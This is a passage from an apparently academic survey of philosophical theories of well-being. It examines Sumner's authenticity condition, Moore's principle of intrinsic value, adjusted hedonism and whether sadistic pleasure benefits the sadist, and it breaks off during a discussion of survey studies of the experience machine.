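Sumner told Mathison that if someone is not autonomous, the theory leaves her well-being undefined rather than setting it at zero. The labourer's verdict on his life is not really his, and Sumner does not want to supply one for him.

Mathison objects that leaving the labourer's well-being undefined violates Sumner's own requirement that a theory of well-being cover every case. The practical consequences are worse, because it becomes hard to say that a proper meal would improve the labourer's well-being, when Sen mentioned him to show how badly off he is.

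The best reply uses Sumner's remark that we should correct for the conditions under which such people formed their expectations. We could ask how the labourer would judge his life if he had been free to develop his own standards. There may be no single answer, since in other circumstances he might have become a monk who wanted little or a merchant who wanted a lot. But if both would dislike going hungry every winter, we can still say that food would help the labourer.

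Simone, another of Mathison's examples, was indoctrinated by her upbringing but judges her life exactly as she would have without the indoctrination, so correcting her verdict by this method leaves it unchanged. The people who raised her may have wronged her without making her happiness worth any less.

### Infants and animals

A newborn baby has not judged its life and has no standards to examine, but its life can clearly go well or badly. Hawkins, in *Subjectivists Should Say*, raises a similar problem for every theory that derives a person's good from her attitudes. She argues that disliking something, in the sense these theories need, means taking a general stance towards it, and that this probably requires at least simple concepts. Humans begin to acquire concepts at about three months, and some animals may never have any. Yet it would be bizarre to deny that a newborn's pain is bad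 for it.

A defender could credit newborns with simpler attitudes, such as an impulse to get away from whatever hurts. Hawkins thinks this would technically save the theory but lose its appeal, because the idea that attitudes could make things good or bad seemed plausible only when we had more sophisticated attitudes in mind. She proposes instead that pain is bad because of how it feels, unless the person has a positive attitude towards it. For instance, people enjoy eating burning hot food and jumping into freezing lakes.

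Hawkins adapts an argument about a deep massage that hurts more and more over an hour, while the person's enjoyment stays the same. If the enjoyment merely outweighed the badness of the pain, the massage would get steadily less good for the person, but it doesn't seem to. Hawkins concludes that enjoyment cancels the badness altogether. She calls the resulting theory "almost pure subjectivism" because it never contradicts anyone's attitudes, and newborns have none to contradict.

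Sumner could adopt this and add that pleasure, too, is good by default, so that a calf benefits from the pleasure of warm milk. He could then say that the labourer's hunger is bad for him and his small mercies good, even if the labourer's overall verdict does not count. However, an adult can learn to welcome pain for bad reasons. If the labourer has learned through years of servitude to take pride in an aching back, Hawkins's rule would make the ache good for him, unless we also require that the pride be his own. So the autonomy condition is still necessary for adults, but it would limit what their attitudes can change rather than apply to every benefit.

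### Inauthentic misery

If happiness counts for less when it is misinformed or not the person's own, it seems that misery should too, for consistency. Sumner's book treats the two alike, though Mathison reports that Sumner has since found the matter more complicated. In one example, Frank is deeply depressed because he thinks Jim does not love him, but Jim does. On the information test, Frank is doing much better than he thinks, because the truth would delight him. Mathison finds this unbelievable, just as it was hard to believe that a mother's grief is less bad for her because her son is really alive. Mathison also notes that Sumner considers physical pain in the experience machine to be as bad as pain outside it.

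Requiring happiness to be autonomous raises a similar problem. Suppose we halve the value of life satisfaction that is not the person's own, so that 10 becomes 5. If we treat dissatisfaction the same way, −10 becomes −5. Now suppose that George, a once cheerful man, joins a cult whose leader teaches him that life is nasty and the world is about to end. Halving his dissatisfaction would imply that he is better off than someone who became equally dissatisfied independently.

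We could say instead that a lack of autonomy always makes things worse, and put George at −15. But this rule would also lower the score of a prince who grew up with such luxury that an ordinary good claret at a friend's lavish dinner convinces him that his life is going terribly, and he is surely doing better than he thinks. To know which way to adjust, we would already need to know how well George and the prince are doing, apart from what they think.

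Mathison concludes that authenticity should not be a condition of misery. Many people will agree about Frank, but Sumner then has to explain why authenticity is a condition of happiness and not of misery. He wanted people to be informed so that they would judge the lives they actually have, and that reason applies equally to someone who judges her life to be bad.

The most promising reply separates the two parts of satisfaction, feeling and judgement. Frank feels terrible, and he also judges that his life lacks love. The feeling is as bad as it seems, but the judgement is false, so we can discount the judgement without discounting the feeling. This explains why it would be callous to tell Frank that his misery hardly counts, and it treats happiness and misery alike. But it also means that the deceived husband's good feelings count in full, and only his favourable judgement of his marriage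 counts for less. Authenticity then matters less to how well a person's life goes than Sumner intended.

### What holds the theory together

Berkovski complains that Sumner adds two conditions to happiness to get the right answers in awkward cases, without explaining why they belong with it. Aristotle also thought a good life required several things, including friends and wealth, but he explained these as equipment for the excellent activity of the soul. Sumner's information condition provides no argument against a hedonist who thinks the deceived husband is doing fine. Berkovski also suspects that if well-being requires self-examination, the theory is heading towards one on which wisdom and virtue matter and happiness is an artificial extra.

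Sumner values happiness because it expresses a person's approval of her own life, which is why it must be both informed and her own. If she is deceived about her marriage, she is approving of a marriage she does not have. If other people have given her all her standards, the approval is really theirs. Self-examination does not have to lead to virtue, since a gambler can examine his life thoroughly and go on gambling.

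This reply makes it harder to explain why the person must also feel good. Heathwood's anxious woman with the high-powered career may know all the facts about her life and have carefully examined her ideals. She approves of her life as it actually is, and the approval is her own, but on Sumner's account she is not happy, because satisfaction includes feeling. The calf with its milk has the feeling without the approval. Each seems to have something good, and Sumner has not explained why well-being should require both feeling and approval.

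## Whether the value of an experience can depend on anything outside it

All of these positions, except the view that only felt experience counts, make the value of a happy experience depend on something besides how it feels, such as what the person is happy about, whether it really happened, or how she acquired her standards. Hedonists have a general argument against any such dependence, which starts from a principle that Moore stated, though he was not a hedonist.

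### Moore's principle

Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, calls a kind of value intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, depends only on the thing's own nature. So a thing cannot gain or lose intrinsic value when only its surroundings change, and two things that are exactly alike must have the same amount of it.

Moore explains the idea with a theory on which "better" just means "better fitted to survive". Goodness would then be objective, but the same type of human being could be better in one environment and worse in another. He thinks people who insist that goodness is objective would dislike this theory as much as the theory that goodness is a matter of taste, because they really want a thing's goodness not to vary with its circumstances. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, also notes the temptation to link these two ideas. But someone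 who thinks a false joy is worth less than a true one is not making value subjective, since whether the friend got the post is an objective matter.

For the two women with their messages, the principle yields a short argument:

1. Experiences that are exactly alike in themselves have the same intrinsic value.
2. The two joys are exactly alike in themselves.
3. A thing is good for its own sake to the degree that it is intrinsically good.
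4. So the two joys are equally good for their own sake, whatever happened to the friends.

The first step is Moore's definition, and there is little to gain by disputing it, but the next two steps are open to dispute. The second treats the joys as exactly alike because they feel exactly alike, which follows only if there is nothing more to an experience than how it feels. The third assumes that a thing's history cannot make it valuable for its own sake, and the example of the widow's wedding ring has already put that in doubt.

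Even if the argument succeeds, it supports Bentham less than it seems to. Moore counts a loud sound and a soft one as different in nature, as he does a yellow circle with a red spot and one with a blue spot. Gloating feels different from joy, so they too differ in nature, and the principle allows any difference in value between them. To conclude that they are equally good, a hedonist must add that only a pleasure's intensity and duration affect its value.

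### Pens, dresses and coats

*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) argues that philosophers often confuse the distinction between final and instrumental value with the distinction between things whose goodness lies in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. If we treat these as the same distinction, anything good only because people find it pleasant becomes a mere means to pleasure. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. Nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold, but someone who longs for a mink would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka.

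Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen served its purpose long ago, but Kagan thinks the world is richer for its existence. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, considers this the most powerful example. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. As with the widow's ring, if people are right to value the dress for its own sake, its final value depends on its history.

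Korsgaard explains such cases by arguing that things get their value from outside, from our interest in them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this confuses what gives a thing value with the features people value it for. The conventions of chess make a move legal, but whether a particular move is legal depends on where the pieces are. Similarly, pleasure might be good only because people want it, but if they want it purely for its feel, its value still depends on the feeling itself. The dress is a better example than the coat because people value it for its history.

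A follower of Moore can reply that the value belongs to the fact that a dress Diana owned still exists, rather than to the dress. Diana is part of that fact, so the fact's value is intrinsic after all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the order of explanation, since we care whether the dress exists only because we already value the dress.

The reply is more natural for happiness, since we can easily say it is good that a woman is happy about something that really happened. Unlike the fact about the other woman, this fact includes her friend's success, so the two facts can differ in value under Moore's principle. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002), in *Hedonism, Preferentialism, and Value Bearers*, argues that hedonists should not attribute value to facts, because they value the experience itself, which happens at a time and place and, unlike a fact, feels like something. That seems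 right about hedonists, but their critics can attribute value to facts, and then Moore's principle is not a problem for them.

Tucker denies that Lincoln's pen, Diana's dress or the coat has final value, and thinks that the value of such things is sentimental. The pen matters because Lincoln used it to free people from slavery, and freeing them was good. Its value therefore comes from the value of something else, and final value is not supposed to be derived in this way. Similarly, the dress would be worth less if Diana had been a villain.

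This argument is persuasive about the pen. It also counts against the idea that joy is better when its object is more worthwhile, since joy at a friend's success would then get some of its value from that success. But by the same reasoning, compassion has no final value either, because it is good only if suffering is bad, and it sounds wrong to call the value of compassion sentimental.

Tucker's argument also doesn't apply to conditions that have no value of their own. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a rare stamp, which would lose its value if the Post Office printed a few hundred million more, even though the stamp itself hadn't changed. Rarity is not good in itself (some diseases are rare), and they point out that a condition of something's goodness need not be good. A rule that discounts false pleasures can likewise treat truth as a condition with no value of its own. It lowers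 the value of a person's joy that a friend got a job if the friend didn't get it, even if the job wasn't worth having.

These examples show at most that final value *can* depend on a thing's relations to other things, and a reader who is unmoved by Diana's dress may doubt even that. They don't show that the value of happiness depends on such relations, as a rare stamp's may. We can tell whether a mistake lowers the value of a joy only by comparing cases of joy, such as the two messages.

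### Where to put the badness

Suppose a man spends an hour gloating over his rival's broken leg. The hour contains 10 units of pleasure, but we judge it to be worth nothing on balance. The injury itself is worth −40, whatever anyone feels about it. We can still disagree about why the hour is worth nothing despite the pleasure.

Perhaps pleasure is good only on some condition, such as having a decent object, and the pleasure of gloating has no value because it does not meet that condition. Pianalto (2009), in *Against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, thinks that the value of all pleasure depends on its relation to other goods, because pleasure evolved as a signal that an animal was doing something good for it and as an incentive to continue. He holds that the same should be true of pain. But the pain that some people feel in an amputated foot is a false signal, and it is no less bad for that.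 The evolved function of pleasure and pain therefore seems to be a poor guide to their value.

Massin would reject the conditional view for a different reason. He defines a pleasure as a mental episode that has an object and is finally good for the person who has it, so a pleasure that isn't good for that person is a contradiction. A critic could accept this definition and say that gloating only feels like pleasure, so the definition doesn't settle the disagreement.

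Moore could not say that the pleasure loses its value either, since he thought a thing's intrinsic value was the same everywhere. Yet he believed that admiring something real was better than admiring something imaginary. He reconciled the two with the idea of an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. The gloating man's pleasure would then still be worth 10 and the injury −40, but the whole, in which he enjoys the injury, would be worth less than −30.

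Alternatively, the pleasure may keep its value while something else in the hour is bad. Hurka takes this view, treating malice as an evil in its own right.

| What has gone wrong | Injury | Pleasure | Further badness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pleasure has lost its value | −40 | 0 | None | −40 |
| The whole is worse than its parts | −40 | 10 | −10, for the combination | −40 |
| Something bad accompanies the pleasure | −40 | 10 | −10, for the malice | −40 |

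This hour alone gives us no reason to prefer one row to another, but the rows differ if we change the case. Suppose the man is still glad that his rival is hurt, but a drug has numbed him and he gets no pleasure from it. If malice is bad in itself, as in the last row, his hour is now worth −10 rather than 0. On the other two accounts it is still worth 0, because he has no pleasure that could lose its value and no enjoyment of an injury that could spoil the whole. Anyone who thinks malice is as bad without pleasure as with it should therefore prefer the last row.

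The same test gives a different result for false happiness, so the badness need not lie in the same place in every case. If the only thing wrong with the joy at the false report is that a false belief accompanies it, then a woman who misread the same message and did not care about it would have lost just as much. That is hard to accept, because her mistake hardly seems to matter. More plausibly, the falsity affects the joy itself, or the whole to which the joy belongs.

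Berkovski thinks the choice matters for a man who often tortures cats and enjoys it. If enjoyment is worth nothing without a decent object, no amount of torture will make his life better. But if the enjoyment keeps its value, Berkovski argues, then with enough torture the man will end up better off than a generous person. This follows only if each session adds more value to his life than it takes away. If he gains 10 units from the pleasure and loses 8 because he takes it in torture, his net gain is 2 per session, or 1,000 after five hundred sessions, but if he loses 10 each time, his net gain stays at zero.

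The question is therefore whether the badness increases as much as the pleasure does. If the pleasure has lost all its value, doubling the pleasure still leaves its value at 0. The other accounts need a further rule to ensure this, and Hurka rejects such a rule because he thinks malice can never be as bad as the injury it is about.

The choice also affects how easily we can separate what is good for the man from what is good for the world. If malice is a separate evil, we can say it makes the world worse while his hour is still worth 10 to him. If the pleasure itself is worthless, we would naturally conclude that the hour was worth nothing to him. We could say the pleasure is worthless only to the world, but then we must explain why the condition applies to one kind of value and not the other.

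### Whether a benefit must change the person

Kagan, who gave the example of Lincoln's pen, also gives an argument that supports hedonism about well-being. He suggests that even if a pen can be valuable because of its history, a benefit has to be a benefit *to* someone, so it must make a difference to that person. A person is a body and a mind. The wife's secret affair makes no difference to her husband's body or mind, so it cannot make him worse off, although we might still say that his life, which includes his marriage, is worse.

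A change in the body is not enough, since Silvio's undetected tumours changed his body and seemed to do him no harm. But Kagan needs to claim only that some change is necessary. This claim is appealing when we think of remote events. If a stranger I once met on a train recovers from an illness and I never hear of it, it seems odd to say that I am better off, however much I hoped she would.

It is less appealing in the case of the husband. A woman can become an aunt while asleep, because her sister gives birth in another country, and we may agree that this alone has not changed *her*. But the husband's wife has wronged him by betraying him, and many people think that someone can be wronged, and be worse off for it, without feeling anything. Kagan can answer that being wronged is different from being harmed. He may be right, but his answer relies on a view about harm that does not follow from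 the observation that people consist of bodies and minds.

Another reply accepts that a benefit must change the person but denies that the two women are in the same state of mind. If the object of a pleasure is part of the pleasure, the woman whose friend got the post has a joy that the other woman lacks. Berkovski compares this with the case of a tennis fan who shakes hands with a Roger Federer lookalike. In one sense, the fan never had the experience of shaking Federer's hand, but in another he had the same experience he would have had with Federer.

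Berkovski finds it hard to believe that things outside the mind could be parts of a pleasure. He compares counting them as parts to deciding that the word "desk" will mean a desk together with the phone on top of it. We can use the word that way, but what everyone else calls a desk is still there. Also, if Federer's victory at Wimbledon is part of a fan's pleasure, the fan is related to part of his own pleasure only from a distance. Berkovski says that thoughts may depend on what they represent, but that pleasures are not supposed to represent anything.

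That last claim seems true of the pleasure of a hot bath but false of joy, since nobody can be pleased that her friend got the post without thinking that her friend got it. The more serious problem is that both women have that thought. If the object of the joy is what the woman takes to have happened, it is in her mind, but it is the same for both women. If the object is the success itself, only one of them has it, but the success is no more in her mind than Federer's victory is in the fan's.

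The reply therefore works for views about fit but not for views about truth. A gloating man and a woman overjoyed for her friend differ in what they are pleased about, and that difference is in their minds, so someone who accepts Kagan's argument can take it into account. But anyone who thinks the joy at the false report was worth less to the woman who felt it has to reject the argument, at least for some benefits.

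### Two objections to adjusted hedonism

Anyone who adjusts the value of pleasures has to answer two objections that Berkovski considers. One is the externality objection, which rests on the assumptions that only a thing's internal features determine its value and that a pleasure's only internal feature is its intensity. On this view, since the value of a life depends on the value of its pleasures, nothing outside those pleasures should affect the life's value.

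Berkovski thinks an adjusted hedonist can answer this by separating what a pleasure is worth from what it adds to the person's welfare. In the earlier example, the deceived husband took 20 units of pleasure in his wife's devotion, and the discount for falsity reduced this to 4. The hedonist can say that the pleasure keeps its value of 20 but adds only 4 to the husband's welfare. Moore's principle would hold for lives as well, because writing books and floating in a tank that simulates writing books are different ways to spend a life.

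The answer is consistent, but it leaves 20 units of value, only 4 of which benefit the husband, and it is unclear what role the other 16 play. A simpler answer is to deny that final value depends only on internal features, as those who accept the stamp example already do.

Berkovski thinks the heterogeneity objection succeeds. If the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether its object is real or noble, a hedonist has to explain why, and the explanation can't be that reality or nobility produces more pleasure. Reality or nobility is then a second source of value, and the theory is no longer hedonism. He argues that treating the pleasure and its object as an organic unity doesn't help, because the object's own nature still affects the value.

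Part of this objection repeats the old charge against Mill, and Fletcher's answer applies again. A factor can affect how valuable a pleasure is without being valuable itself, so an adjusted hedonist can deny that truth is a second good. But Berkovski is right that the hedonist still has to explain why truth should matter, since on this view welfare depends on truth as well as pleasure.

Berkovski goes too far, however, when he concludes that the adjusted hedonist and the opponent of hedonism disagree only about words. A hospice nurse might do her work well but have felt no pleasure in it, or in anything, since her husband died. If virtue is a good in its own right, her work makes her life better in at least one way. An adjusted hedonist must say that it adds nothing to the value of her life, because she feels no pleasure whose value could be adjusted. Berkovski misses this difference because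 he compares Feldman with Aristotle, who thought that a good person always enjoys acting well.

### How the four positions score the five hours

Each score below is the value of an hour to the person who has it. The first column follows Bentham. The second uses a merit of 1.5 for a friend's success, 1 for a sensation, 0.5 for a life of deprivation and 0 for an injury, and leaves out desert. The third counts a false pleasure at a fifth of its amount, and the last applies Sumner's two conditions. Other numbers would be as reasonable, but the same factor would decide each verdict. The electrode, which many people would reject first, need not lose any value in any column.

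| The hour | Only the feeling counts | It must fit its object | It must rest on what is real | It must be informed and the person's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 10: amount of pleasure | 15: a friend's success merits joy | 10: the success happened | 10: she knows the facts and judges by her own standards |
| False report | 10: amount of pleasure | 15: the success she believes in merits joy | 2: there was no success | 0 to 10: how she would rate the hour if she knew |
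| Electrode | 10: amount of pleasure | 10: a sensation has neutral merit | 10: nothing he enjoys is unreal | 10: if he would stand by it |
| Rival's injury | 10: amount of pleasure | 0: an injury does not merit joy | 10: the leg is broken | 10: if he would stand by his malice |
| Trained contentment | 10: amount of pleasure | 5 if she is pleased with her lot, more if with her garden and neighbours | 10: her lot is real | No score: her standards are not her own |

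## Whether pleasure in another's suffering is good for the person who feels it

The hour the man spent gloating over his rival's broken leg was worth either 10 or nothing to him, depending on the theory. His case is fairly mild, since he didn't cause the injury. A torturer who enjoys his work is a harder test, because hardly anyone wants to say anything good about his pleasure.

As in the case of Ted Bundy, the claim that pleasure in another's suffering is good for the sadist is different from the claim that it makes the world better. The most comprehensive form of hedonism, as Heathwood describes it, includes both claims, and Bentham did not separate them when he called even the pleasure of ill-will good while it lasts. But many of the arguments bear on only one of them.

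### The same torture, with and without enjoyment

Fletcher defends a version of the claim about the world. He thinks critics often compare the wrong cases. Suppose a man can either play football with someone or torture him, and the torture would produce more pleasure on balance. A hedonist would have to call the torture the better outcome, but the two cases differ in the act and in how much the other man suffers, as well as in whether the pleasure is malicious. Fletcher therefore compares two cases in which X tortures Y and Y suffers 100 units of pain. In one, X gets no pleasure, and in the other he gets 50 units. The cases differ only in X's pleasure, so the remaining question is whether that pleasure makes the second outcome any better. A hedonist thinks it does, and values the outcomes at −100 and −50.

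Many people will still say no, but Fletcher suspects that other considerations distort their answer. They carry over their horror at the act, though it is equally wrong in both cases. They imagine that the victim sees the torturer smile and suffers more, so Fletcher stipulates that nobody can tell whether the torturer is enjoying it. They also judge the torturer's character. A hedonist agrees that the capacity to enjoy torture is a bad trait, because someone who has it is likely to cause more pain, and people easily move from that judgment to thinking that the pleasure itself is bad. Lastly, the scene is more repugnant because the pain is needless.

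To avoid a case involving needless pain, Fletcher imagines two dentists who each pull a tooth to save a patient from later toothache. Both work as painlessly as they can, and their patients suffer equally. One dentist feels nothing about the pain, while the other secretly enjoys it. Fletcher thinks it is no longer so obviously wrong to say that this pleasure has some value. He accepts that some people will still prefer the outcome with the dentist who feels nothing. But if even one malicious pleasure has value, malice alone does not make a pleasure worthless.

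But pulling a tooth also hurts much less than torture. On Hurka's rule, where the badness of malice depends on how bad its object is, we should expect to mind the dentist less than the torturer even if nothing distorts our judgement. We can separate the two explanations by adding a surgeon who must amputate a leg without anaesthetic. He works as gently as he can but secretly enjoys the screams. Suppose, for illustration, that malice is half as bad as the pain it is about.

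| Who enjoys the pain | Victim's pain | Pleasure | What the enjoyment adds if pleasure simply counts | What it adds if malice also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturer | −100 | 50 | 50 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Dentist | −10 | 10 | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Surgeon | −100 | 50 | 50 | 50 − 50 = 0 |

If we misjudge the torturer's pleasure because the pain he causes is needless, the surgeon's pleasure should seem about as acceptable as the dentist's. If the amount of suffering matters, the surgeon's pleasure should seem closer to the torturer's, and to many people it probably will. The dentist example therefore supports hedonism less than Fletcher hopes, though it remains awkward for anyone who thinks malicious pleasure is always worthless.

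### A sadist with no victims

J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), considers a case with no victim. He imagines a universe with only one conscious being, who wrongly believes that there are others and that they are in terrible torment. The thought delights him. Unlike Moore, Smart prefers this universe to an empty one, and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to harm.

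Smart admits that the deluded sadist is repugnant, but thinks he can explain why. If we had received an electric shock as children whenever we tasted cheese, we would now find cheese itself disgusting. In our universe sadists invariably do harm, so we have come to dislike sadism itself in much the same way. If their schemes always backfired and did a great deal of good, we would feel better about them. We can easily tell whether we dislike a state of mind or its results when it sometimes leads to good and sometimes to bad, but this is harder with sadism because its results are always bad.

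This plausibly explains how the repugnance arose but, like Silverstein's account of why people care about truth, it doesn't show that the attitude is mistaken. Our admiration for kindness could be explained in a similar way, since kindness usually does good. The delusion also complicates the example, because a person who discounts false pleasures would discount this one whatever it was about. Smart isn't much inclined to argue with those who disagree. Actual sadism does so much harm that everyone has reason to abhor it, so he thinks disagreements about its value in itself will rarely affect what anyone does.

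### The sadist who misses the torture

Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, is more concerned with what the sadist gains from the pleasure. He imagines three people near a public torture. The first is a good person, and the sight sickens him. The second is a sadist who enjoys it. The third is a sadist who would have enjoyed it just as much but walks past without noticing.

Law is willing to grant that the good person is the best off of the three, because his character gives him access to many sources of well-being that the sadists lack. The two sadists lack these equally, but the second person has at least had some enjoyment, so Law concludes that the third is the worst off.

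Someone might object that watching the torture makes the second man more sadistic and so takes him further from a happy life. Law answers that both men may already be so hardened that one more occasion makes no difference. Another objection is that sadists are like addicts, who get a brief thrill and then suffer much more from guilt and self-disgust. Law doubts this is true of all sadists. Even if it were, the pleasure could still be good in itself.

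The idea that cruel people are miserable is an old one. Schopenhauer thought that malice grows out of inner suffering, and that very wicked people always look unhappy except in moments of glee or when they are pretending. Hassan (2025), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, suspects that Schopenhauer dismissed joyful cruelty too quickly. Schopenhauer's claim seems impossible to refute, because it implies that a sadist who looks cheerful is hiding his misery. And if Schopenhauer is right, hurting others or watching them suffer relieves some of the sadist's own pain. Law doesn't mention this relief, but it is a benefit even if the cruelty later adds to the sadist's suffering, as Schopenhauer also believed.

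Law's example shows that the sadist may not suffer for his pleasure, but not that the pleasure is worth having. A critic who thinks malicious pleasure is worthless will say that the two sadists are equally well off, and one who thinks it is worse than worthless will say that the third man is better off without it. Law replies that sadistic pleasure does not feel significantly different from the pleasure of reading a good book or scoring a goal. He says that treating it differently just because it comes from an immoral act begs the question. But he assumes that only how a pleasure feels can matter, which his critics deny. By the same reasoning, the joy at the false report would be worth as much as the joy at the real success, and many people who agree with Law about sadists would not accept that.

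### A benefit and a good life

Law is more convincing when he separates what benefits a person from what makes a life good. Nobody would call a life spent only scratching itches and throwing screwed-up paper into a bin a good one. Yet if two lives were otherwise identical, the one with an extra moment of such pleasure would be very slightly better. Similarly, a life of evil pleasures could be bad even though each pleasure did the person some good.

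He uses this distinction against Robert Adams, who holds that a good life consists in enjoying what is excellent. Adams says that schadenfreude is bad in a way that makes our lives less excellent. That could be true without the pleasure being worthless to the person who feels it. For example, a poet who publishes some bad verses makes his collected works less excellent, but he may have greatly enjoyed writing them.

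Adams could answer that the excellence of a person's life is part of how well it goes for him. The second sadist then gains some pleasure but loses some excellence, and whether he is better off overall depends on which is larger. The loss can't lie in his character, which was already as bad as it could be, or in how he feels later, so the hour itself must make his life worse. This is easier to believe of a decent man who once, to his surprise, enjoys watching someone suffer. But he would probably be ashamed of it afterwards, and hedonists would also count that shame as bad for him.

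### Cruelty and self-respect

The philosopher Geoffrey Scarre argues that utilitarians need not accept that sadistic pleasure benefits anyone. Law sets out his argument as follows:

1. Self-respect is an essential part of well-being.
2. Nobody can have self-respect without respecting others.
3. A person who takes satisfaction in cruelty fails to respect others.
4. So a gain in sadistic satisfaction cannot be a gain in well-being.

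Scarre acknowledges that the second step can be challenged. A racist who thinks people of other races don't deserve good treatment can abuse them without thinking less of himself. Scarre replies that the racist is wrong about his own happiness. If he could imagine how other people experience their lives, he would discover more rewarding ways of relating to them, such as affection and sympathy, and would respect himself more deeply.

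Law answers that the racist may be honest in business, good to his family and kind to animals, and may respect himself for this. His self-respect might be shallower than it could be, but it is still self-respect. Law also accuses Scarre of confusing two questions: whether it is best for a person to have a character that takes no pleasure in cruelty, and whether a man who already takes pleasure in it gains anything by indulging it. The answer to the first may be yes, but that doesn't settle the second.

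Hugh Upton's *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* (2000) presents Scarre with a dilemma. If sadistic pleasures only partly undermine self-respect, the problem remains. If they destroy it completely, that can only be because Scarre stipulates it, and utilitarians have no reason of their own to accept the stipulation. Scarre answers that sadists insult human qualities they share with their victims, and so cannot respect themselves as human beings. But a sadist might never notice that he was insulting himself, so this answer will not persuade anyone who thinks that only experience affects well-being. Also, if nobody can have any well-being without self-respect, the argument implausibly implies that the sadist doesn't benefit from his dinner or his warm bed either. If self-respect is only one part of well-being, he can lack it and still gain in other ways.

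Scarre, in *Utilitarianism and Evil*, also suggests that some pains are good for us. A man who has done something callous and is untroubled by it may benefit from coming to feel painful remorse, and not only because this might stop him from doing it again. We can test this claim with Law's method. Two murderers die in their cells one morning. One spent his last night in remorse, and the other slept soundly. Some people will think the remorse did the first man good, perhaps because he finally understood what he had done. They should find it easier to believe that enjoying cruelty does a sadist harm he cannot feel. Others will say that remorse made the first man a better person but left him worse off, because his last night was painful.

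### A capacity that goes wrong

Playford (2018), in *No, It Isn't*, answers Law on Aristotelian grounds. He accepts for the sake of argument that sadistic and innocent pleasures feel alike, but thinks it is a mistake to judge a pleasure apart from what produces it. In his view, we ought to take pleasure in good things. When someone gives cheerfully to charity, her capacity for pleasure is working as it should, and her pleasure adds something good to the gift. A sadist's capacity for pleasure is malfunctioning when he enjoys a torture, because he is taking pleasure in the wrong sort of thing, and Playford considers this a further evil on top of the torture.

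This account explains why pleasure seems important to a good life even if it is not always good. A person who never feels pleasure either has nothing good in her life or cannot respond to what she has. The account also fits Playford's view that someone who rightly kills a badly injured animal to end its suffering would be wrong to enjoy the killing. This case closely resembles Fletcher's sadistic dentist, since the act is right and the harm necessary. Yet the two philosophers react in nearly opposite ways, so it seems unwise to rely much on either reaction.

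Playford concludes that evil pleasure is not good for us, so he must say that the malfunction is bad for the person who has it. But some malfunctions are harmless or even welcome. Suppose a quirk of the brain gives a woman intense pleasure whenever she hears a vacuum cleaner. Her capacity for pleasure is malfunctioning, but she seems lucky to have the quirk. Playford could reply that vacuum cleaners are not evil. But then the sadist's pleasure is bad because torture is evil, and the idea of a malfunction adds little.

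The sadist who missed the torture has the same faulty capacity as the one who enjoyed it. But an Aristotelian can say that living well consists in using our capacities, not merely having them, so a fault does more damage when it operates. This is probably the best answer to Law's example, because it gives a reason to think the sadist who saw the torture is worse off even though his character didn't change. It will convince only those who already think that functioning well as a human being makes a person's life go well.

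### From the sadist's good to the world's

Another of Law's examples compares two worlds. In one, a superhero fights crime and never hurts criminals more than he must, but he enjoys their suffering. The other is identical except that he doesn't enjoy it. If his pleasure benefits him, a utilitarian has to prefer the world in which he feels it, and most people would find that hard to accept. Law objects that utilitarians count a sadist's pleasure in favour of torture at all, even if they condemn the torture overall. If a victim suffers 100 units of pain and thirty spectators get 1 unit of pleasure each, the spectators' pleasure raises the total from −100 to −70, although most of us think a cheering crowd makes a torture worse.

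The utilitarian infers that the superhero's pleasure is good for the world because it is good for him. This inference relies on what Bramble, in *Welfarism*, calls pure welfarism, the view that the value of a world depends only on how well off the individuals in it are. Impure welfarists think a world's value can also depend on other facts about these individuals' well-being, such as what kinds of pleasure they feel. They can therefore say that the superhero's pleasure is good for him but makes the world no better, or makes it worse.

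Pure welfarists can deny that malicious pleasure benefits the person who feels it, as some adjusted hedonists do. Or they can agree with Irwin Goldstein that such pleasure is morally offensive to feel but still benefits the person. On his view, we think the pleasure has no value because we mistake the badness of the person who feels it for badness in the pleasure.

We can check for this confusion by keeping the superhero's character fixed. Suppose he is just as sadistic in both worlds, but in one he has a heavy cold and cannot enjoy anything. If only his character bothered us, we should think the cold makes the world slightly worse by taking away his pleasure. Few people would say so. Goldstein could reply that the feeling is offensive as well as the character, and that the cold prevents the feeling. But if that offensiveness makes the world worse, then the world contains something bad that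 is not bad for anyone, which a pure welfarist cannot accept.

Giving up pure welfarism also has a drawback. Bramble quotes Simon Keller's worry about making individuals worse off to uphold a value that benefits nobody. If Smart's universe is worse than an empty one, it is not worse *for* anybody, since its only inhabitant is happy. A less remote case is a bedridden old sadist whose doctor could show him a film of actors pretending to suffer, which he would believe was real torture and thoroughly enjoy. If his pleasure would be good for him but bad for the world, the doctor has a reason to leave him bored that has nothing to do with anyone's interests. Some people will readily accept this reason, while others will find it overly scrupulous.

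When there is a real victim, the sadist's joy may make the world worse by harming her. She would surely hate to learn that her screams had entertained someone. Fletcher stipulates that she never finds out, so her pain stays at 100 units, but anyone who thinks the deceived husband is worse off without knowing it can say the same about her. If the sadist's enjoyment harms her more than it benefits him, even a pure welfarist can say that it makes the torture worse. She would hate his enjoyment partly because he got something good out of hurting her, which would make little sense if his pleasure did him no good.

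## What surveys show about people's judgements

The arguments about the deceived husband, the experience machine and the sadist all appeal to what "most people" or "many people" would say. Since about 2010, some researchers have asked people whether they would give up real life for a more enjoyable illusion, and others have asked whether they would describe someone who feels wonderful but lives badly as happy.

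### An offer to leave the machine

Anyone who refuses Nozick's experience machine also keeps the life she already has, so her refusal might have little to do with valuing reality. Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario (quoted in Ross, *A Response to The Experience Machine*, 2022), a man comes to your door and explains that someone plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay, in which case he will remove your memory of the conversation.

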